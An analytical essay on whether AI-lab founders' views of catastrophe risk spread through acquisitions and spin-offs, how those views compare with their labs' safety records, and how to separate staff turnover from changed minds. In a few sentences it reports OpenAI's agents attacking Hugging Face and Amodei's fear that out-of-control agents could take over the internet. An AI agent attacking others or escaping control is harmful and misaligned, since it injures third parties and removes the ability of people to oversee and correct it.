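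DeepMind's leaders evidently thought the agreement was not enough, because they spent years negotiating for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that their proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. *The Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, said they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would instead review DeepMind's work, which left oversight with the company whose control DeepMind's leaders had tried to limit.

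The founders had also reportedly made Google promise to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. That condition weakened in February 2025, when Google removed a pledge not to develop AI for weapons from its published principles. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, but his signature doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about military AI as the world changed or had adopted his employer's position.

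### How a small company came to run Google's AI

The sale of DeepMind should have made almost no difference to the average estimate of catastrophe risk at Google. If 75 people whose estimates average 20% join 50,000 whose estimates average 5%, the combined average is 5.02%. But Google left DeepMind in London as a separate unit with its founders in charge, two of the conditions under which Kim found that acquired workers were more likely to stay. The average inside the unit could remain at 20% as long as the founders kept hiring people like themselves.

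In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of both. DeepMind lost much of its independence, but Hassabis, one of its founders, gained authority over nearly all of Google's AI research and more influence than the ethics board ever had. He also became responsible for Gemini, Google's competitor to ChatGPT, so he had to race against the companies he wanted to slow down. In November 2022 he had told *Time*, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things," as Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*.

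Both remaining founders, Hassabis and Legg, still express concern, and both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. In 2025 Hassabis declined to give a probability of doom but told Lex Fridman that it was not zero and probably not negligible. Legg co-wrote a paper that year on how to prevent severe harm from AGI, and he still gave even odds of a minimal form of AGI by 2028, much as he had in 2011. Hassabis said in June 2026 that the broad course of his original plan had gone "unbelievably well" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

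It is harder to show that they persuaded anyone else at Google. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in 2025 that he thought the underlying risk was pretty high, though he expected humanity to rise to the challenge. He may have got this view from Hassabis or from public evidence. The case of Geoffrey Hinton, now one of the world's most prominent pessimists about AI, is a reason not to give DeepMind too much credit. He was not known for fearing extinction when he joined Google in 2013, after it bought his three-person company. He became alarmed a decade later, as language models improved, and left in 2023 so that he could speak freely.

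Hassabis's authority shrank in August 2026, when he became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and began reporting directly to Pichai. Hassabis told staff in a note that AGI was close and that getting the next steps right was critical for humanity (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Engineers said they feared the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down (Nolan, 2026, *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*). Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its research autonomy.

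Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind before the sale, so the unit still has a leader from the company Google bought. He does not necessarily share his early colleagues' opinions, however, and his doctoral supervisor was LeCun. Hassabis may not have passed on his views to newer staff either. In Fortune's *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (2026), one former employee described him as "more of a guy who is known but not seen" and contrasted him with Dario Amodei. This is the account of a single unhappy former employee, but if staff rarely met Hassabis, he had to rely on managers to pass on his views.

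### Suleyman at Microsoft

Suleyman left DeepMind for another job at Google in 2019, and in 2022 he co-founded Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired him, his co-founder Karén Simonyan and most of Inflection's roughly 70 staff, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Although Microsoft had not bought Inflection, Britain's competition regulator later treated the hiring as a merger and cleared it.

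Suleyman became head of Microsoft's consumer AI, where he had high rank and colleagues he already knew, but he did not bring Legg's fear of extinction with him. In 2023 he had told *MIT Technology Review* that talk of existential risk was "a completely bonkers distraction" from practical problems such as privacy and bias. He wanted strong oversight, but extinction was not his main reason. He had pressed harder than DeepMind's other founders for its ethics board, and his 2023 book, *The Coming Wave*, called for strict containment of AI and synthetic biology, mainly because he expected people to misuse them and governments to lose control.

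His emphasis changed after more than a year at Microsoft. In November 2025 he announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence, very capable AI that stays within limits and serves people. He wrote that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how humans could keep such systems under control. The following month he said Microsoft would stop developing any system at risk of escaping its makers' control.

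Suleyman may have revised his beliefs as models improved. Microsoft's situation also changed, because until October 2025 its contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI independently. Once the company was free to build superintelligence, its head of AI had to say something about the danger, and promising restraint helped to distinguish Microsoft from its rivals. Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer had both signed the extinction statement the year before Suleyman arrived, so the company did not need him to introduce the subject.

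### Deals in which fear of catastrophe played no visible part

Noam Shazeer took a different attitude to risk from one company to another. He helped invent the transformer at Google, then left in 2021 because Google would not release a chatbot that he and Daniel De Freitas had built. They founded Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire both men, along with about 30 of Character.AI's 130 staff. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini.

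If Shazeer brought a view of risk back to Google, it was that the company had been too cautious. By then Google had been releasing chatbots for more than a year in response to ChatGPT, so he had little persuading left to do. He also stayed less than two years, leaving for OpenAI in June 2026, according to Nolan.

Amazon's June 2024 deal with Adept seems to have had even less to do with catastrophe risk. Adept was building AI agents to operate office software, and Amazon hired its chief executive, David Luan, and much of its team. Adept said its original plan would have required too much attention to fundraising. Many acqui-hires probably happen because a small company cannot afford the computing power its researchers want, whatever the staff believe about the risk.

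### Spin-offs

An acquisition usually dilutes a minority's opinion, but a spin-off can create a company where everyone shares it. If 100 people in a laboratory of 1,000 put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and the other 900 put it at 5%, the average estimate is 7.5%. If ten of the worried people leave and start a company, the average there is 30%, while the old laboratory's average falls only to 7.3%.

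Whom founders choose to work with matters a great deal, as two companies started by people who left OpenAI in 2024 show. Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence that June. The company said safe superintelligence would be its only goal and product, so that commercial pressure could not distract it. Mira Murati launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 with about 30 people, roughly two-thirds of them from OpenAI. Thinking Machines promised to test its models for misuse and share what it learned about safety, but its main aim was to make AI easier to understand and customize. Both founders had been senior at OpenAI during the same crisis, so having worked there can't explain the difference between their companies.

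Both companies raised at least a billion dollars before they had a product to sell, as Burton and colleagues' findings would suggest. Investors evidently did not need the founders to hold any particular view of catastrophe risk.

Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in 2025, and Barret Zoph, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with two colleagues. Sutskever's plan for Safe Superintelligence has also shifted. In late 2025 he said he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, so that the world could see what it was dealing with, than in working in private until superintelligence was ready. This seems to be one founder changing his mind, which in a company that small can change the plan almost at once.

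Discovery Loop, the newest large spin-off, has copied the legal form of Anthropic, a cautious laboratory, but has an aim that many researchers find alarming. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to found it with three well-known colleagues. It is a public benefit corporation, and Dean said that being outside a public company would let the team make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest, Nolan reports. It aims to build models that improve themselves with little or no human help, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). Most of Field and colleagues' interviewees ranked automated AI research among the most severe risks. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is an investor and will supply the computing power.

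### The purchases of 2026

SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 is a poor test of whether beliefs move between companies, because Elon Musk controlled both. SpaceX has since bought Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, and Nvidia has bought Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. There is no public evidence yet that either purchase changed anyone's views on catastrophe risk. Nvidia and Hugging Face had both argued for open models before the sale, so any agreement between their staff may not be a result of it.

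### When does a view survive the move?

The three best-documented deals differ in several ways that could matter.

| | DeepMind to Google | Inflection to Microsoft | Character.AI to Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who moved | The whole company | Most of about 70 | About 30 of 130 |
| Leader's position | Head of the unit, later of nearly all Google's AI research | Head of consumer AI | Co-leader of Gemini |
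| Separate unit | Until 2023 | A new division | No |
| Published or reported safety guarantee | Ethics board with control of AGI | None | None |
| Leader's stated view before the move | Extinction is a serious risk (Legg) | Misuse matters more than extinction | Google is too cautious |

Whether views of risk carry over seems to depend more on the rank of the people who move than on their number. DeepMind's staff were a tiny fraction of Google's, yet Hassabis eventually ran Google's AI research. Most of Inflection's staff moved together but brought no visible fear of extinction, because their leader did not emphasize it. A separate unit probably also helps, since it lets the founders keep choosing their own colleagues, and Kim's data show that it helps to retain them. Written guarantees seem to help least. Google signed an unusually strong one and still refused DeepMind independence, although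 the clause on AGI could still matter if it remains in force.

The three deals in the table are very little evidence, since four conditions that can each be present or absent make 16 combinations. They are also deals that journalists found interesting, and nobody has published a survey of either company's staff before and after any of them. Kim's much larger study can show which acquired workers stay, but not whether those who stay come to agree with the new owner.

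Companies also choose whom to buy, and founders can sometimes choose whom to sell to. Google was willing to sign an agreement about AGI in 2014, when most technology companies would have found the idea absurd. Its leaders may have agreed only because they wanted DeepMind, or some of them may already have taken the danger seriously. If they had, part of the view that DeepMind seemed to bring to Google was already there.

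## Do founders who state a high risk run more cautious laboratories?

Google raced to build Gemini after Hassabis took charge of its AI research, even though he worried about catastrophe. To find out whether worried leaders usually run more careful companies, we need separate measures of what leaders believe and what their companies do.

### What the leaders have said

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) collects public statements about extreme risk by the leaders of nine AI companies. The table combines some of these statements with Hassabis's answer to Lex Fridman and a figure that Amodei gave at an Axios event.

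| Date | Leader | Stated chance | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Sam Altman | "Probably, most likely" | AI leads to the end of the world | None |
| September 2023 | Elon Musk | "Above zero" | AI kills everyone | None |
| 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg | None | Deception by AI, which he put among "longer-term theoretical risks" | "Longer-term" |
| October 2024 | Elon Musk | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None |
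| June 2025 | Sam Altman | None | Living through the singularity will feel "impressive but manageable" | None |
| July 2025 | Demis Hassabis | Not zero, probably not negligible | "Doom" | None |
| September 2025 | Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |

Things could go "really, really badly", in Amodei's phrase, without anyone dying, so he may not be more worried about extinction than Musk. Altman's 2015 remark about the risk was half joking, since he added that people would build great companies in the meantime.

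The Future of Life Institute attributes Amodei's 25% estimate to his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, although he had used the figure four months earlier. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned in the essay of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and wisely.

These statements support only a rough ranking. Amodei and Musk have sounded the most worried and Zuckerberg the least, with Hassabis and Altman in between. Altman is the hardest to place because his tone has changed. In 2023 he asked the US Senate for federal licensing of AI, but two years later he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

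### How cautious are their companies?

The index is also the broadest attempt to grade the companies' conduct. The institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. Scores run from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+).

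| Laboratory | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Average of four domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | D+ | 2.68 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | 2.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D | 2.00 |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | F | 1.25 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F | 0.43 |

The index is partly circular. One indicator scores whether a company's leaders warn the public about catastrophe, so a worried founder can raise the company's score by speaking publicly. Companies also score points on two other indicators for answering the institute's questionnaire and for endorsing the institute's statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The last column therefore leaves out the domain that contains these three indicators, along with the existential safety domain. The order of the five laboratories stays the same.

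The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and one of its experts, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction, so its panel will probably mark down companies that dismiss the danger. The panel does not seem to favour the institute's donors, since xAI got an F even though Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. A bigger problem is that the institute relies mostly on public information and cannot check what companies claim, so a low grade may reflect secrecy as much as carelessness.

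Safety frameworks are a narrower measure. The index scores them using questions from SaferAI, a nonprofit, about whether a company looks for risks systematically, sets measurable thresholds, plans safeguards and makes somebody responsible. All five laboratories have published a framework, and California now requires the largest developers to publish one, so having one is weak evidence of a founder's beliefs. Companies can also break the commitments in their frameworks.

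In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the published behaviour of 16 companies with eight promises that companies began making to the American government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The study provides no evidence about Musk, because his company xAI never made the promises.

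Pausing or withholding a model looks like better evidence of caution because it costs money. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead. Zuckerberg also delayed a model by several months, although his view of catastrophe risk is nearly the opposite of Amodei's.

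Counting pauses would be a bad way to rank laboratories by caution. A company whose agents have just attacked someone, as OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, has more reason to pause than one that has had no such incident, so the least careful laboratory could pause most often. Governments can also order a pause. In June, days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security.

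### Why five laboratories are too few

It is easy to calculate a correlation between the founders' fears and the index scores. Suppose we rank the leaders from most to least worried as Amodei, Musk, Hassabis, Altman and Zuckerberg. Their laboratories rank first, fifth, third, second and fourth in the index. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings match exactly, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated:

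correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

= 1 − 6 × (0 + 9 + 0 + 4 + 1) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.3

Five laboratories can be ranked in 120 orders, and 41 of those would have a correlation of at least 0.3 with the leaders' ranking, so the observed correlation of 0.3 could easily be chance.

The result also depends heavily on which companies we include. Without xAI, the correlation rises to 0.8. If we keep xAI and add the French company Mistral, it is 0.6, because Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, dismisses warnings about extreme risks as "distraction tactics" and his company came last in the index. The Chinese company Z.ai is a counterexample, because its chief executive signed the call to ban superintelligence, yet the company has no published safety framework and scored 0.88.

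With five laboratories, only a perfect match between the rankings would pass the usual two-sided test of statistical significance. A researcher would need about 30 laboratories to have a good chance of detecting a moderate correlation of 0.5, and far fewer exist at the frontier. The laboratories also differ in age, wealth and market position, any of which could affect how careful they are.

Laboratories also do not act independently. Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's. If a worried founder also makes rivals more careful, comparing laboratories will underestimate the founder's influence. Individual cases can at least show how a founder's stated fears and the company's conduct come to differ.

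### Musk and xAI

Musk called AI an existential threat nine years before he started xAI, and in 2026 he told the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI that it "could kill us all". Yet the index's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. The company has a safety framework with some useful thresholds, but the framework doesn't connect crossing a threshold to a decision about release. xAI published no data on whether its models could automate AI research. The reviewers also cited reports that people had used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce child sexual abuse material on a large scale.

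xAI ranked fourth in the previous edition of the index, which Fortune (2025) covered, and seventh in this one. Part of the fall may come from silence, because xAI did not return the questionnaire for the first time. The Grok scandal is harder to excuse as a lack of disclosure, though it tells us more about xAI's attitude to ordinary safeguards than about its attitude to extinction.

By mid-February 2026, six of Musk's eleven co-founders at xAI had left. They included Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, the two whom the index lists as signatories of the 2023 extinction statement. Babuschkin left to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, among other things. Neither man publicly blamed xAI's approach to safety, but *The Verge* reported that a former employee had called safety "a dead org" at the company. The departures may have made xAI's leadership less worried on average,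 even if Musk's own opinion never changed.

Musk could be sincere about the risk and still see little need for a conventional safety team. When he launched xAI in 2023, he argued that a very curious AI that cared about the truth would want to keep humanity around, because people are more interesting than a world without them. Someone who believes this will put effort into making a model curious and blunt, and may regard many of the usual safeguards as training it to lie. The argument is weak, since biologists find mice interesting and still kill them in experiments. But it shows why a founder's estimate of the danger doesn't predict what he will do about it, which depends on what he thinks makes AI safe.

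### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. According to the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the ASL system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

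Anthropic had loosened parts of the policy before 2026. It originally promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without the detailed warning tests it had promised for ASL-4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that it had replaced the original rules in an October 2024 revision and had defined the capabilities that would trigger ASL-4.

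Anthropic (2026) lists smaller changes in its online version history. In 2024 the company admitted it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security had to withstand.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. It separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what the company thought the whole industry should do, and it dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic instead promised to publish safety goals and grade itself on them, but did not consider them binding. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

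Anthropic gave three reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high.
- Governments had acted slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- No company could meet the highest safety levels alone. The research organization RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

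The third reason is an odd one for dropping a promise to pause, because such a promise matters most when the safeguards are impossible. Otherwise, the company can build them. Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time its models became dangerous enough to need these safeguards. Without that help, the old policy could have required Anthropic to stop, and the company changed the policy before that happened.

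Anthropic argues that stopping alone would do little good. In June 2026 it said that a pause by one company would mainly change who was in the lead (Babu, 2026, *What happens when AI no longer needs us to improve*). If that is true, it was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

Karnofsky (2024) took a more generous view in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, arguing that if-then commitments were like an early version of a product, which companies should release before it was ready and then keep improving. On this view, critics should expect revisions and ask whether they solve the problems the company has found. Karnofsky is not a neutral judge of Anthropic, since he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company soon after writing this. His argument also works better for thresholds and tests than for a promise to stop, which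 people make because they expect to be tempted to break it.

Critics mostly saw the new policy as a retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits the old policy with stronger safeguards and with encouraging other companies to write frameworks, but concludes that Anthropic was giving up on hard commitments. One of the index's reviewers thought the change had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

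Later revisions restored some outside control but did not restore the promise to pause. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic was still free to pause whenever it thought it should, but did not require it to. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

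### Amodei's reply

By September 2026, Amodei could easily be accused of inconsistency, because he had given a one-in-four chance that things would go really badly, yet his company had just dropped its promise to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which can be read as his answer, he now argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable.

Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He compared studying the dangers that way to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had since changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could take over the internet.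 He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would try to reach an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support for a slowdown, though President Trump rejected one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk qualified his support, adding that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

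Amodei's argument about timing is plausible but also convenient for someone who wanted to keep building. If a laboratory always thought its next model would be the first one worth studying, it would never stop. What Anthropic did next is therefore better evidence of how cautious it is than the essay.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay freed staff for security work, and that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

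The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended for the industry, and it slows Anthropic only a little. METR, the nonprofit that evaluates Anthropic's models, found that they were improving nearly twice as fast as they would without AI help. Working without any AI for 14 days would therefore lose Anthropic only about a week of progress, and it loses less than that because it can keep using its older models.

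The six-week delay is more substantial, but *Tech Trenches* objects that outsiders can't check it because they never saw the original schedule. The blog also points out that Anthropic had already listed a delay of more than a month as a business risk in its October filing for investors. The blogger still believes the company delayed something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

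### Why do worried founders press on?

Musk and Amodei were both worried about AI before they had laboratories of their own to promote, so insincerity, though the simplest explanation, is more plausible for particular statements than for whole careers. When Musk told jurors that AI could kill everyone, he was suing a competitor, and Amodei announced his delay eleven days after his company's shares began trading. Both men could have believed what they said and still timed it to their advantage.

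Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Their leaders disagree about catastrophe, so competitive pressure is a more likely explanation than four separate changes in belief. Some of the companies explicitly made their commitments depend on what rivals do, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on the subject. But competition doesn't explain why Anthropic and xAI, which face many of the same rivals, score so differently. Competition may limit how cautious a founder can be but still leave some choice within that limit. For example, a company with a lead of several months can delay a model by six weeks and still be ahead.

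The net-positive belief fits Amodei particularly well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on who builds AI and how, so he treats a 25% chance of disaster as a reason to build carefully rather than to stop.

This belief can justify speeding up as easily as slowing down. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but neither he nor *Core Views* specifies what evidence would show this. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks safe AI is possible or why he expects to notice if he is wrong.

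A fourth explanation comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organizations often adopt formal rules because outsiders expect them to. The rules make the organization look respectable, but following them strictly would interfere with the work. Managers therefore keep the rules separate from the work and avoid close inspection, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. This can happen without anyone lying, because the people who write the rules may believe in them while their colleagues work as before.

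xAI fits this description quite well. It has published thresholds, but nobody outside the company can tell who must act when a model crosses one. OpenAI's framework has a similar weakness, since its leaders can overrule their own safety advisers.

Anthropic fits this pattern less well. It rewrote its popular promise to pause in public and took the criticism, which suggests that its leaders expected the old wording to bind them. If the policy had been only for show, they could have kept the promise and quietly ignored it. They said the policy had also pushed the company to build better filters against biological weapons. Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed a training run, though its own rules no longer required it to. Its practice was then more cautious than its policy, the reverse of the gap that Meyer and Rowan described.

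## Can staff turnover be told apart from people changing their minds?

Dario Amodei says he changed his mind about slowing down. Anthropic was also growing so fast that many of its employees in late 2026 had not worked there a year earlier. If a survey had found its staff more worried than before, existing employees could have reconsidered, as Amodei says he did, or newcomers could have been worried before they arrived. A short formula can separate these two effects if someone asks the same people the same question twice.

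### The formula

Stayers are staff present at both of the dates being compared. Leavers are present only at the first date, and joiners only at the second. The figures in the example are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Stayers' average estimate of catastrophe risk at the first date | 8% |
| S1 | Stayers' average estimate at the second date | 12% |
| L | Leavers' average estimate at the first date | 20% |
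| J | Joiners' average estimate at the second date | 6% |
| l | Leavers' share of the first staff | 0.25 |
| j | Joiners' share of the second staff | 0.4 |

A laboratory with these figures could have started with 100 people, lost 25 and hired 50, which leaves it with 125. Its average at each date combines two groups:

first average = (1 − l) × S0 + l × L = S0 + l(L − S0)

second average = (1 − j) × S1 + j × J = S1 + j(J − S1)

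Subtracting the first from the second gives:

change in average = (S1 − S0) + j(J − S1) + l(S0 − L)

In the example, the average falls by 1.4 percentage points, from 11% to 9.6%. The increase in stayers' estimates adds 4 points, the arrival of less worried joiners subtracts 2.4, and the departure of worried leavers subtracts 3. An outsider who saw only the averages would think the staff had become less worried, even though the stayers had raised their estimates by half.

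Economists use the same formula to study whether an industry becomes more productive because its firms improve or because better firms replace worse ones. Melitz and Polanec (2014), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit*, explain that the formula compares joiners and leavers with stayers at the same date to show how much the average would differ without each group. Some older methods instead compare every group with the initial overall average. In the example, they would attribute only 2.85 points to the stayers, although the stayers' average rose by 4. Melitz and Polanec found that for Slovenian manufacturing, where productivity rose by 40–50% between 1995 and 2000, the older methods misattributed up to 10 percentage points of the growth.

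They also give large firms more weight than small ones, which is useful for studying laboratories because some employees have far more say than others. Suppose half the stayers put the risk at 4% and half at 12%. If everyone has an equal say, the average is 8%. If a reorganization then gives the 4% group three-quarters of the say, the weighted average falls to 6%, although nobody has left, joined or reconsidered. A study of a laboratory's beliefs should therefore report both the weighted and the unweighted average.

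The two overall averages can't reveal the three terms on their own. These imaginary laboratories all fall from 11% to 9.6%, with the same numbers of leavers and joiners:

| Stayers | Leavers | Joiners | Stayers' term | Joiners' term | Leavers' term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, then 12% | 20% | 6% | +4 | −2.4 | −3 |
| 10%, then 10% | 14% | 9% | 0 | −0.4 | −1 |
| 11%, then 9.6% | 11% | 9.6% | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |

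The people who stayed became more worried at one laboratory, did not change at another and became less worried at the third. Headcounts, like those available for OpenAI, show how many people left and joined (l and j), but not what any of them believed.

### Learning from generations

Sociologists have the same problem when they study public opinion, which can shift because people change their minds or because younger people replace older ones. In *Where does social change come from?*, Firebaugh (1992) separated these two causes for American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988. Both contributed substantially to the move away from traditional attitudes. The replacement of older people by younger ones contributed steadily, while the contribution from people changing their minds was erratic from one survey to the next.

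Firebaugh could separate turnover from changed minds using repeated surveys of different people. The group of Americans born in the 1940s had mostly the same members in 1972 and 1988, so a change in its average answer mostly reflects changed minds. A laboratory could try something similar by asking staff for their start dates. In the worked example, doing so at the second date would show that stayers average 12% and joiners 6%, so the joiners' term is −2.4.

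It would not separate the future leavers from the 11% average at the first date, so the stayers' and leavers' terms would still be combined in a single figure of +1. With a quarter of the staff leaving, the stayers could have started anywhere from 0% to 14.7%, so their estimates could have risen by as much as 12 points or fallen by as much as 2.7. The shortcut works better for countries because whether people die has little to do with what they think about gender roles, whereas people may well leave a laboratory because of what they think about AI.

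### How often do adults change their minds?

A panel, which questions the same people repeatedly, avoids this problem. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) used panels from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Members of each panel answered questions three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 measures of opinions and habits, such as church attendance and views on abortion.

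The researchers needed three rounds of questions because people often change their answers without changing their minds. Someone may misread a question or answer it in a bad mood. If she says yes and then no because she has changed her mind, her third answer will probably be no. If her opinion has not changed, her third answer is about as likely to be yes as no.

One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second rounds. If all those changes had been temporary, about 129 people would have kept the new answer in the third round. Instead, 147 did, which is evidence of a lasting change in only about 18 people, or 0.8% of the sample.

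This was typical. On most questions, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change, and the share was never above 5%. About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) used a different statistical method and treated each question in each panel as a separate case. Settled opinions best explained the answers in 71% of the 536 cases, lasting change best explained them in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive.

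If AI researchers were like this, almost any large change in a laboratory's average estimate would have to come from hiring and departures. Even if 5% of the people who stayed raised their estimates by 50 points each, the average among those who stayed would rise by only 2.5 points.

However, the 2020 method does not detect shifts that everyone shares, which a serious AI incident might cause. If an incident raised every employee's estimate by 4 points, their relative positions would stay the same, so the method would show no lasting change, while the formula above would record all 4 points. Shared shifts were uncommon in the survey data, though. In the 2021 paper, a model with no lasting change and no movement in the average fitted 83% of the cases acceptably.

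Other research finds more change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), which combined results from long-running panels, found strong support for lasting change during adulthood. But the changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, so the findings differ on how rare lasting change is, not on whether most people keep most of their opinions.

### Are AI researchers comparable?

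The exceptions Kiley and Vaisey found suggest that AI researchers change their minds more often than the public does. The strongest evidence of lasting change came from a question about confidence in the executive branch. Its wording stayed the same, but Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush during the 2008 to 2012 panel, so people were judging a different government. A question about the danger of AI changes in the same way, because "AI" meant much weaker systems in 2023 than in 2026.

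Opinions on gay rights also changed and stayed changed, at a time when the subject was prominent and political leaders were changing their positions. On some other questions, people under about 30 changed more than older people. Changes also lasted better when something external supported them, such as joining a church or a political party. A researcher who signs an open letter about AI may likewise find it hard to return to an earlier view.

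On the other hand, the warnings in Field's experiment barely changed AI experts' views of catastrophe risk, so those views may be as settled as other people's views on abortion.

Direct evidence is scarce. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 352 researchers in 2019 who had answered a 2016 survey. Only 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. In 2016, these 49 as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2062. In 2019, they moved that date to 2076. Over the same period, the forecast from separate samples of the whole field moved only from 2058 to 2060.

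This could mean that researchers who had been in the field longer were growing more sceptical while newcomers kept the field's average steady. But the change among the 49 was not statistically significant, and the new sample answered a question with a slightly easier definition. Zhang and colleagues thought their study was the first to ask the same people again for a forecast of AI progress.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a larger panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make monthly forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 of the panel's experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) answered the same question twice, nine months apart. They predicted AI's effect on society by 2040 on a scale where credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and the rise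 of humans 10.

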